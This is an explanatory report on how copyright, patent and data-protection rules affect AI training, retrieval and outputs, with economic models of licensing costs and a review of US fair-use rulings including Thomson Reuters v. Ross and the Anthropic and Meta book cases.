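# Do copyright, patent and data-rights rules slow the spread of AI?

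## Which intellectual property rules touch AI, and at what point?

Intellectual property law gives people and companies control over things that anyone could otherwise copy freely, such as a novel, the design of an engine or an unpublished recipe. It affects developers of artificial intelligence because they build their systems by copying. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, gets its abilities from training on an enormous body of text, much of which belongs to other people or companies. During training, a computer passes the text through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts the text well.

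Copyright owners want a say over the use of their works in AI training, and usually payment. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed more than 10,000 public comments on copyright and AI for its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). In these comments, AI companies and their investors warn that requiring licences would severely hold back the technology, because nobody could negotiate them for so many works. Artists and publishers fear that unlicensed training will flood their markets with competing material.

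The companies' warning is a claim about speed, which evidence can help assess. Copyright, patent and privacy rules in the US, the EU, the UK, Japan and China may affect the pace of AI, even though legislators did not write them for that purpose. How much a rule affects it depends on what the rule protects, where in an AI system it applies and which kind of speed one measures.

### What the rights protect

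Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, such as the wording of an article, the notes of a song or the image in a photograph. It arises as soon as the author sets the work down, without registration, and in the US and Europe it usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Only the owner may reproduce, distribute or adapt the work, unless the law makes an exception. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas, so any newspaper may report in its own words that a minister has resigned. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a copyright law for the digital market, nobody needs copyright permission to analyse "mere facts or data". EU law also grants some narrower rights alongside copyright, including one that lets press publishers control how internet services use their articles.

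A patent covers an invention, such as a chip design or a method of compressing a model. The inventor has to apply for it, show that the invention is new and publish how it works. In return, the inventor can stop others from making, using or selling it, normally for 20 years from the application. Someone who comes up with the same invention independently still infringes. In the US, copyright and patents both rest on a clause of the Constitution that empowers Congress to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by granting authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times (González Salmerón, 2025, *Can Copyright Survive AI?*). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues from this clause that copyright law fails its own purpose where it impedes the spread of knowledge.

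A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI companies protect their training methods, and the weights of many of their best models, as trade secrets. The protection can last indefinitely, but it applies only against theft, breach of confidence and similar misconduct, so a rival who works out the same method independently may use it.

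Data rights are legal controls over data other than copyright, chiefly people's rights over information about themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 requires organisations that handle personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, and in many cases lets people object or demand erasure. These rights do not depend on the person having created anything, so permission under copyright law does not satisfy privacy law. The 2019 copyright directive states that anyone who processes personal data while relying on it must still comply with the data-protection regulation.

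There is no worldwide copyright or patent. Treaties oblige most countries to protect foreign authors, but whether a copy is lawful generally depends on the law of the place where it is made. US law therefore applies to an engineer who copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia. Patents also work country by country, so an inventor without a Japanese patent cannot stop a factory in Japan from using the invention. Data law reaches further. The EU's data protection regulation applies to companies abroad if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even if they move their servers elsewhere.

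### One newspaper article, three points of contact

On 21 July 2023 the Hungarian website balatonkornyeke.hu published an article about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The website's owner, Like Company, later sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). An article like this can come into contact with an AI system at three points.

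Training is the first stage these rules touch. A developer's software downloads the article, moves it between storage systems, converts its format and perhaps places it in several filtered collections, making another copy at each step. The developer then loads the collection onto faster storage, and the machines briefly copy the text again as they feed it to the model in batches. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that compiling such a collection clearly engages the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make copies, and that training engages it too. Whether the finished model also contains a copy depends on the model. Most text leaves only a statistical trace, but models memorise some passages, and a model that can produce a passage almost word for word without a user supplying it must hold that passage in its weights in some form. Anyone who later copies those weights may also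 infringe, even if they took no part in training. This matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Kozsó's name and plans are also personal data, so privacy law applies separately to the same copies.

Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The chatbot fetches web pages or documents and passes them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some services search the live web, while others search their own database of copied documents. Both involve copying. The copy may be deleted within seconds or stay in the conversation history. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz points out in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* that the resulting answer may have no connection to what the model saw in training. For example, it can draw on an article published this morning even if the model's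 training ended a year ago.

The last point at which these rules can apply is the AI's answer. If the answer repeats the article's wording or follows it closely, it may infringe the reproduction right, and because it reaches the public, it may also engage the right to make the work available. Philipp Hacker, another legal scholar, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has accepted that even eleven words can count as a reproduction if they carry the author's originality. Copyright doesn't protect bare facts at this stage either. In the dolphin case, Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool and local critics of the plan, neither of which appeared in the article. Such invented details don't copy the article, but they may still raise a problem under EU data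 law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

A ruling on one of these acts often leaves the others open, because they are separate copies that different companies may make in different countries for different purposes. A developer can therefore win the argument about training and still have to change its chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treated the acts separately when he advised the Court of Justice on the dolphin case. In his view, the press publishers' right does not cover training, because training is not an "online use" of a press article, but retrieval is such a use. He regards training on protected works as generally lawful in the EU. According to Rijo, he would find that the chatbot's use of articles infringed only if the chatbot got round a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer followed the article's way of telling the story so closely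 that nobody would need the original. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. The U.S. Copyright Office also holds that different uses during development and deployment need separate consideration, but it adds that a court should look at each copy in light of the overall purpose.

### Permission, with and without asking

The ordinary way to use a protected work is to get a licence, a contract in which the owner allows the use, usually for money. The owner may refuse or set any price.

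Legislators and courts also allow some uses without a licence. A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy protected works for automated analysis. The European Union's directive defines TDM broadly as using software to analyse digital text or data for information such as patterns and trends. That definition predates ChatGPT, and most of the European argument about training is about how to interpret it. Under EU law, commercial users must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right, or opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for instance an instruction to crawlers in a website's code. Under fair use, the US counterpart, courts decide case by case whether unlicensed copying is allowed, based on four factors.

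A statutory licence lies between a free exception and a negotiated deal. It lets people use a work without asking the owner, in return for a sum fixed by the law or a public body. American musicians have long recorded cover versions of released songs on these terms. Hacker proposes a royalty or levy of this type for AI in Europe, since he thinks the mining exception covers training but leaves authors with nothing unless they secure a contract. The choice of arrangement makes a large difference to the speed of AI, because an owner who can refuse a licence can block a use altogether, while a statutory licence only makes the use more expensive.

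### Three speeds

People who say a rule "slows AI" may mean that it slows model improvement, product releases or adoption. Model improvement can be measured by what each year's best model can do, and product releases by launch dates in each country. Adoption is the rate at which businesses and people start using AI once it is on the market.

A country can adopt AI quickly without training frontier models, the most capable of their time, because it can import them. In the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of four options for reforming copyright, officials wrote that they knew of no frontier training in British data centres. Yet the share of British firms using AI rose from 16% to 25% in about a year. UK-based staff do help to build frontier models, but their design work involves little copying, and the training runs take place abroad. A copyright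 rule can therefore push training out of a country while the engineers stay.

Copyright rules can also delay a model's release in a country without slowing the model's development. One option in the assessment was a market-access rule, which would require any model sold in Britain to comply with UK copyright law, wherever it was trained. Officials expected some foreign developers to delay their best models there or leave if licences cost too much relative to British sales. The models might still improve as fast as before, since Britain is a small part of the market that pays for them.

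### Slowing and redirecting

A rule can also change the direction of AI without slowing it. Developers who cannot copy one newspaper's archive may license another, use older works whose copyright has expired, or train on text generated by other models. They may move training, investment or product launches to a country with looser rules. The work may pass to other firms. Several commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that requiring licences would favour companies that already own large stores of data or can afford to buy them. Developers may also change the product, since a chatbot that gives the facts of a news story and links to the article runs a smaller legal risk than one that retells it paragraph by paragraph.

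Each of these burdens developers, and a large enough burden slows them down. Money that a developer spends on licences can't go to computing power, and a substitute for the best data may produce a worse model. But the size of the delay has to be measured, and the fact that an activity has left one country doesn't show how long the delay is. Much of the public argument skips this measurement. A minister worried about losing data centres can correctly call a relocation a serious loss, while a researcher worried about the global pace of AI can correctly say that it caused no slowdown.

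### What an effect would look like

A rule slowed AI if AI would have spread faster without it. Researchers cannot observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually from a similar country that did not adopt the rule.

Comparing a country that tightens its copyright law with one that doesn't works only if the law leaves the second country unaffected. That condition fails when AI projects relocate from the first country to the second. Suppose countries A and B each train 10 important models a year, and A then tightens its law. Three years later, A trains 12 and B trains 18. A simple before-and-after comparison shows no harm, because A has grown. Comparing A with B gives a loss of 6, because B added 8 models and A added only 2. Now suppose both would have reached 15 without the change, which sent three projects from A to B. A's true loss is then 3, and the world's is zero. The comparison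 with B doubles A's loss because it counts the three projects twice, once as missing from A and once as added to B.

Comparing countries to measure the effect of copyright rules works only if they are alike in everything else that matters, and they seldom are. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, cheap and plentiful electricity, investors willing to risk large sums and a small pool of specialists, and the US leads most countries in several of these. British companies produced around 11% of the world's "notable" models in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The UK government considers copyright a likely barrier to frontier training at home, but allows that scarce computing power and high energy costs may also have contributed to the fall. The timing supports that caution, because the law stayed much the same while the share fell. Since 2014 it has allowed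 text and data mining for non-commercial research and left commercial developers to seek licences. Copyright may have hurt more as models came to need more text, but the figures cannot separate that effect from the rising price of computing.

Even the baseline is uncertain, so the assessment described two possible futures if the law is left alone. In one, training stays in permissive countries and few owners of openly available works get paid. In the other, foreign court rulings or better technical blocks make licensing common. A British reform would look costly for developers compared with the first future, but much less so compared with the second, where they would be paying anyway.

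Surveys avoid some of this by asking firms directly, but the respondents have a stake in the rules, and the surveys tend to group several laws together. The assessment cites a trade body's finding that nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays, but says copyright's part in those delays is unclear. Specific actions by firms are better evidence. If a company sells a finished product in one country and withholds it in another, computing power and talent cannot explain the gap, because the model already exists. The remaining explanations are differences between the two markets, including their languages, their size and all their laws. If the company then launches soon after a regulator or court settles a question about one particular rule, there is a strong case that the rule caused the delay. Training that never took place leaves no such evidence, and developers rarely publish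 what data they used, what they paid for it or which projects they dropped.

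## How could a rule about copying change the speed of AI?

A copyright rule can change the pace of AI only by changing people's decisions, such as how much computing power a developer buys or whether a photographer keeps uploading pictures. Strict rules can slow AI by making training data expensive or risky to use, but weak rules can also slow it if people stop making that data. Economists have tried to work out which effect is larger, and their answers depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

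### A fee for each work

Money that a developer spends on licence fees can't be spent on computing power, and the fees can be large. According to the UK government's assessment, Microsoft reportedly pays HarperCollins authors $2,500 per book under one deal. At that price, a million books would cost $2.5 billion. A developer who pays by the work also tends to pay more for each new model. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) draws on research finding that each equal step up in quality takes a multiple of the data needed for the previous step.

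So far, paid-for data has been a small part of the cost of AI. UK officials compared the £2.2 billion revenue of the global market in AI training datasets with the £197 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2024. The ratio is about 1%, and they concluded that the cost of data has little effect on what users pay. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites estimates that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware for 47–65% and energy for 2–6%.

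The 1% is a poor guide to what a strict rule would cost. The market figure, from a market-research firm, counts only data that somebody paid for, but developers have copied a great deal of protected work from the web without paying. If they had to license all of it, the share would rise, and nobody knows by how much. The investment figure also covers much more than training models.

### From a bill to a delay

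A simple calculation turns a licence bill into a delay. Suppose a developer's computing power grows g-fold a year, and licences take a share f of its budget. It can then buy only 1 − f as much computing power as it otherwise would. It still reaches every level it would have reached, but later, once growth has made up the gap. The delay in years is:

delay = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

The value of g is an assumption. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers purchases worldwide, and a single developer's computing power may grow faster or slower. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table also includes a hypothetical slowdown to 1.3-fold a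 year.

| Share of budget spent on licences | Growth of 1.3-fold a year | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 5 months | 42 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 9 months | 5 months |

A developer that spends 10% of its budget on licences every year stays 42 days behind where it would have been, rather than losing another 42 days each year. The faster computing power grows, the less delay a given bill causes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The million books at $2,500 each would cost it about three weeks of that spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic settled a claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, which is about two weeks' worth.

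Even these delays may be too long, because the formula holds the budget fixed, and a developer with eager investors can raise more money. But the formula also understates the harm from strict rules, because it treats copyright only as an expense and ignores the damage to a model when owners refuse to sell. Peukert tries to estimate that damage. In his model, the usefulness of AI depends on the share of works available for training, raised to the power 2.88, an exponent he estimated from the spread of topics in a large public collection of web images. If a tenth of all works disappear, usefulness drops by about a quarter. The loss exceeds a tenth because the missing works tend to come from particular kinds of owner, which leaves few works on some subjects.

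### Costs that weigh more on small firms

Some costs of complying with copyright hardly depend on a developer's size. Any developer needs lawyers and, if owners can opt out, a system to detect opt-outs. The UK assessment warns that developers might have to recheck a whole dataset before each training run, in case owners have opted out since the data was collected. A multinational that already does this for the EU would pay little extra to do it for Britain, while a small firm might have to build the system from scratch.

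Finding the owners also costs money. Peukert cites estimates that about 13% of the EU's in-copyright books are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or trace, and that clearing the rights to old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning them. Songs are also getting harder to clear, because the number of songwriters and publishers with a stake in each one has tripled in 60 years.

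If these costs come to $20 million a year, the formula gives a delay of about five hours for a developer that spends $40 billion, and three months for a start-up that spends $100 million and grows equally fast. The best models could keep improving almost as fast as before while fewer companies challenge the leaders. Adoption may suffer more than model improvement, because small firms build many of the products that bring AI to particular trades, often by further training an existing model on specialist data. UK officials note that small firms may find it harder than large ones to move that training abroad.

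### Waiting for a ruling

Uncertainty about a rule can also slow AI. Suppose a product costs $100 million to build. It will bring in $180 million if the courts decide that its training was lawful and $50 million if they decide otherwise, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now yields an average profit of $15 million. But if the ruling is due in a year, the company can wait and build only if the decision is favourable. Half the time it makes $80 million and half the time it spends nothing, for an average of $40 million. The company therefore does better to wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

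Competition makes waiting less valuable. If a rival would launch during that year and cut revenue in the favourable case from $180 million to $120 million, waiting would yield only $10 million on average, and the company should build at once. This may partly explain why leading developers kept training on disputed data while owners sued them. A firm has more reason to wait if it would lose little by being late or could not survive a defeat in court.

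Flexible law adds to the uncertainty. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fair use depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it gives developers and creators little guidance in advance and may deter cautious ones. Uncertainty can hold back licensing too. UK officials point out that a developer who builds its business around paying for data may find that a later court ruling makes the same data free, so it has a reason to put off signing a licence.

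### The threat of an injunction

The threat of an injunction can let an owner demand far more than its data is worth. Suppose a newspaper's archive adds $2 million to the value of a chatbot. Before training, the developer would pay at most $2 million for the archive, because it could leave it out. After training, the developer cannot just delete the archive, because its influence is spread through the model's weights, and the surest way to remove it is to train again. If the chatbot earns $10 million a day and a court takes it off the market for 60 days while the developer retrains, the order costs $600 million. Avoiding even a 1% chance of such an order is worth $6 million, three times the value of the archive.

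Economists call this hold-up, and it gets worse as the number of owners grows, since thousands of them can each make the same threat over the same model. The threat is weaker where courts prefer to award damages, and a careful developer can avoid it by agreeing terms before training or by leaving the work out. Hold-up may therefore lead developers to leave data unused, and only rarely lead a court to shut down a product. A statutory licence removes the problem because the owner cannot stop the use.

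### Fewer new works

Creators who expect no pay from AI, or who expect it to take their customers, may produce less. Studies of stock-photo sites have measured falls in output of about a fifth. Peukert's argument rests on the difference between existing works and new ones. Paying for a novel published in 1995 moves money without adding data, because the novel already exists. The expectation of payment for future works can add data, and AI needs some new data because old data goes stale. He estimates that the text language models learn from loses half its usefulness in three to five years, and news goes stale within days.

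Payment may not go to the works that AI most needs. Dai and colleagues model a market in which one AI company buys from many creators. With no rival bidder, the company pays less than the work is worth to society, even though creators hold full property rights. It also prefers typical work, so it underpays the most original creators the most, which the economists call the "originality penalty". As AI models in this market improve, creators rely on them more, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work produces worse models.

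Paying creators for training data could even speed up the adoption of AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a picture site that sells creators' images alongside an image generator trained on them. If the site pays nothing for training data, it has to price creators' images so that even the weaker creator sells enough to stay, because it loses her data if she leaves. If it pays for the data, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The site then charges more for human-made images, and customers turn to the generator, whose quality and price have not changed. Creators end up better off and customers worse off. The result weakens if the generator takes a lot of effort to use.

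### When a fee helps AI and when it stops it

Yang and Zhang combine several of these effects in a two-period model. In the first period, a regulator sets the fee an AI company must pay for each work it trains on and decides how far copyright protects content made with AI. Creators of differing skill then choose whether to work by hand, use the AI tool or produce nothing. In the second period, the company buys data, improves its AI model and sets a new price. Only good human-made work improves the AI model, and competition forces the company to offer the best deal it can without making a loss.

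The best fee depends on how much unused data remains. When there is plenty, as Yang and Zhang think there is for video, the company does not need new works, so a fee only raises its costs. Free use then gives the best model, the highest income for creators and the greatest benefit to society. Creators gain because they use the tool themselves. When developers have used up the existing data, as Yang and Zhang suggest has happened with text, free use can leave the company with nothing new to learn from, because creators stop working by hand if the tool is already good. A moderate fee brings some of them back to working by hand. A very high fee helps nobody, because the company stops buying data, the model stops improving and creators earn nothing from training.

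When data is scarce, a regulator who cares only about the progress of AI should therefore charge developers more than a regulator who cares about consumers would. If AI-made content has weak protection, enough creators keep working by hand that free use is best for AI progress. Strong protection draws more of them to AI tools, which strengthens the case for a fee.

Yang and Zhang prove only the extreme cases. Their result that a moderate fee is best comes from simulations with numbers they chose for illustration, and they do not say what a moderate fee would be in dollars. The model also leaves out the cost of finding and bargaining with owners. Its most important assumption is that human work improves models more than AI-made work does, and they say their conclusions hold as long as that is true. If developers could do nearly as well with AI-generated data, a shortage of human work would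 matter less and the case for a fee would be weaker.

### The case for a statutory licence

Peukert's study compares four rules by their total yearly benefit to users, AI companies and creators, after subtracting the cost of new works and of running the system. He based his numbers mainly on American data, including an experiment that offered people money to give up AI for a while. The experiment suggested that Americans gained about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they paid for it.

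| Rule | Works available for training | Payment to creators | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Royalty set by a public authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, with equal bargaining power | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All but those withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

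The statutory licence ranks first because it keeps every work available and still pays for new ones, while the opt-out ranks last because it shrinks the stock of works and pays for nothing. Most of the $19 billion gap between the licence and the plain exception comes from Peukert's assumption that the flow of new works falls by 21% without pay, an estimate from the stock-photo site Unsplash. In his model, usefulness varies with the square root of that flow, so it drops by 11%, and total benefit varies with the square of usefulness, so it drops by about 21%. An estimate from another site, or a different assumption about how much fresh data matters, would give a different gap.

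Peukert calls the royalty modest, and it is small compared with users' gains, but it is roughly half of what they pay. Creators and the bodies that collect for them get about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep about $2.3 billion. In his model, the price of AI about doubles, but hardly anyone stops using it because people value it at many times its price. Users therefore pay nearly all of the royalty. He assumed AI sales to Americans of only about $2.25 billion a year, which is out of date. If sales are now much larger and new works cost no more than he assumed, the same payment would be a far smaller percentage of sales.

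Peukert advises regulators to set the royalty a little too high, because in his model a low royalty cuts the flow of new works while a slightly high one does little harm. Yang and Zhang find that a high fee can stop a model from improving. The findings differ because Peukert treats technical progress as fixed, whatever developers have to pay. His study can therefore show how a royalty divides the gains from AI, but it offers little evidence on whether a royalty would slow the technology. He expects a slightly high royalty to remain better than a low one unless royalties cut innovation very sharply, but he does not estimate how much they would cut it.

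Owners have reason to dislike the proposal. With equal bargaining power, the licensing market leaves creators $32.2 billion a year, while the statutory licence leaves them $3 million after they pay for the extra works. They would also lose the power to refuse, an objection a US appeals court raised in 2001 in the case music companies brought against the file-sharing service Napster. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the loss to everyone who uses AI, and that a licence could cover only future works and leave existing claims alone. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes that he largely sets aside whether EU law would allow such a scheme. In a comment below that article, Anne Bergman-Tahon wrote in March 2026 that the Parliament had just backed voluntary licensing instead, with 460 votes out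 of 610.

How much creators would earn from a licensing market depends on their bargaining power. Peukert's $32.2 billion estimate assumes that buyers and sellers have equal power, while Dai and colleagues assume a single dominant buyer and find that creators get too little. Each assumption may fit different owners. UK officials report that most known deals are between large rightholders and large developers, and the owner of a big news archive can hold out for a good price, which a lone novelist can't do. Dai and colleagues propose that an intermediary bargain for all creators together and pay the most original ones according to what they add. This would reduce the buyer's power without a state-set price, but they assume that the intermediary knows what each work contributes, which nobody can yet measure.

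### The case for weaker protection

Others would let developers train on copyrighted work without permission. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that if AI brings cheaper knowledge and new creative tools, protecting every owner from every unapproved use may reduce total welfare by far more than the harm it prevents. Some of the best evidence for this view is in Peukert's own survey of research. When Britain and the US lengthened copyright terms, prices rose, with little or no extra creation. In one study, copyright restrictions cut traffic to the affected Wikipedia pages by 20%. But these studies concern longer protection for works that already existed, and introducing copyright can have a different effect. When Napoleon brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas.

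A middle course would let developers train models without permission, then require them to pay owners who can show harm. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an economic model that supports this approach when the effect of stronger copyright on welfare is unclear. Developers would not have to find millions of owners before training, and no single owner could block a model. But developers would face a liability of unknown size, which investors may dislike as much as unsettled law, and an owner would have to prove that one work among billions caused a loss.

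Whether free training is better than a statutory licence depends on how much creators respond to money and how much AI needs their new work. Many people write or take photographs for pleasure or reputation and would continue unpaid. If new works did not make AI more useful, the royalty in Peukert's model would bring no benefit, and a copyright exception allowing free training would rank first.

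## What have US courts decided, and what did the companies do next?

US law has no statutory licence or specific exception for AI training. A developer that copies without permission has to rely on fair use, and it learns whether that defence works only after copying. In 2025 three federal trial judges ruled on the defence in AI cases, and they disagreed about which losses to copyright owners count against it. An appeals court has since upheld one of the rulings, and another case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. The defendants ranged from a start-up founded by three students to Meta.

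### The four factors

Anyone who relies on fair use has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh.

Courts first consider the purpose of the copying. They favour a "transformative" use, which roughly means using a work for something other than what its author made it for. Google won on this point after scanning whole libraries, because a tool that finds which books mention a phrase serves a different purpose from the books. A commercial use that serves the same purpose as the original usually fares badly.

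The court then considers the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a factual summary. It also considers how much was copied relative to what the new purpose requires, so copying an entire book can be fair. Last, it considers the effect on the market for the work, which can include lost income from markets the owner had not yet entered but probably would have.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors rather than counting how many each side wins. In the first AI case, each side won two, and the copyright owner won the case because its two were purpose and market effect, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

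### A search engine trained on a rival's summaries

The founders of Ross Intelligence wanted lawyers to be able to ask a legal question in plain language and get back the relevant passages of court opinions. Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, was the leading legal research service. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write a short summary of each point of law in them, called a headnote, and link it to the passage it summarises.

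To train its search engine, Ross needed questions paired with good and bad answers. Its contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The finished engine returned only passages from about ten million public opinions and did not show users the headnotes.

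Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

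Ross had relied on earlier cases that allowed copying as a hidden step towards a new product. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas answered that those cases concerned computer code, and that the copying in them had been necessary to innovate. He also found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters's market in two ways, by competing with Westlaw and by damaging the potential market for its headnotes as training data. Thomson Reuters did not have to prove that anyone was buying such data. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* reports that Bibas counted the potential market because Ross had failed to show that it did not exist.

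If this second harm, the loss of licence fees for training, counts as market harm, almost any copyright owner can claim it against almost any AI developer, well beyond legal research. The law professor Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, also criticised the court's reasoning about the purpose of the copying. He found little in it to distinguish Ross from the companies that had won the earlier copying cases, except that Ross and Westlaw did the same job.

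Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Its lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that the ruling put the core technology of the AI revolution in question, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. He relied on the same court's decision that April in favour of UpCodes, a company that posts technical standards that governments have adopted as law. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had replaced Westlaw for some customers, deprived Thomson Reuters of licence fees and ended its exclusive use of the headnotes for its own AI tools, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

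A US appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, in the first decision by such a court on AI training. It filed the opinion under seal and released it the next day. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product with the same purpose.

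The commentator Brinsa (2026) goes through the opinion factor by factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The appeals judges accepted that training was a slightly different use but called it "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and it used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Bibas had decided the question of how much was copied in Ross's favor because Ross never showed headnotes to the public, but the appeals judges held that Ross had taken more than it needed. They found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

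That finding would support the result even if no market for training data existed, so it helps owners less against developers whose products don't replace the copied work. The court also noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it created no new text. A chatbot developer can therefore argue that its case differs from Ross's on both points.

The ruling still gives copyright owners an argument, because the court judged the training by the product it served. On that approach, an image generator sold to a stock-photo library's customers looks more like Ross than a coding assistant trained on novels does. Madigan (2026) makes the owners' case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group. Law360 reports in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that copyright lawyers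 expect litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI suits.

Others think copyright should not protect the headnotes at all. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The court said that editors had to choose which facts and reasoning to include, and that those choices show a "creative spark" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

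### Did the Ross case slow legal AI?

Ross closed four years before any judge ruled that its copying was unlawful. By its own account, the cost of defending itself ended the business, but a failed company has reason to blame a rival's lawsuit.

Complying with the law would probably have cost Ross much less. If a lawyer needed half an hour to write each question from the public opinions, replacing the 2,243 headnotes would have taken about 1,100 hours, or seven months' work for one person. At that rate, writing all 25,000 questions from scratch would have taken six or seven person-years, and Ross was already paying a contractor to write the memos. A small firm that avoided the headnotes might have launched a few months later than one that used them.

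Ross's closure did not make lawyers wait for AI search, because Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tool, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes. Ross had also advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, so its customers probably didn't lose a much cheaper service. But Westlaw lost a competitor that might have pushed it to improve, and nobody knows how much faster legal AI would have developed if Ross had stayed open.

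### Two rulings on chatbots, two days apart

The two other rulings of 2025 came from the federal court in San Francisco, and both concerned generative AI. On 23 June, Judge William Alsup ruled in a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had brought against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. On 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in a lawsuit that thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had brought against Meta over its Llama models.

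Both judges held that training a language model on books is highly transformative, because a program that can draft emails, translate and write code does something very different from a book. Both companies won on training. But the judges disagreed about market harm, and neither fully agreed with Bibas.

| Alleged harm | Ross (Bibas) | Bartz v. Anthropic (Alsup) | Kadrey v. Meta (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
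| The product replaces the copied work | Accepted | Authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books | Not shown; Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any of the books |
| Lost fees for training licences | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| A flood of competing new works | Did not arise | Rejected | Accepted in principle, but the authors offered no useful evidence |

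Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licence fees because he thought it was circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Alsup also rejected it, holding that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in training licences.

The flood of competing works is now often called market dilution. Suppose a model learns from thousands of romance novels and its users then publish thousands more. Even if no new book copies an old one, each human author may sell fewer books. Alsup thought copyright law had nothing to do with this kind of competition. He likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one person using a language model can produce far more books than any pupil, with a tiny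 fraction of the effort.

Chhabria expected copyright owners to win many future cases on dilution. He thought it would hurt ordinary romance and spy novels more than books by famous authors. Meta won, he wrote, because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one. The case was not a class action, so his decision affects only those thirteen authors.

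Under Alsup's approach, a developer knows before training that it can use a book it has bought. Under Chhabria's, whether the training is legal depends on what happens to sales after the model's release, which the developer cannot know when it trains and which may differ between cookbooks and thrillers. That uncertainty gives a cautious company reason to wait or to buy licences. Chhabria did not think a win for copyright owners would stop the technology. He wrote that if the companies need the books as badly as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them.

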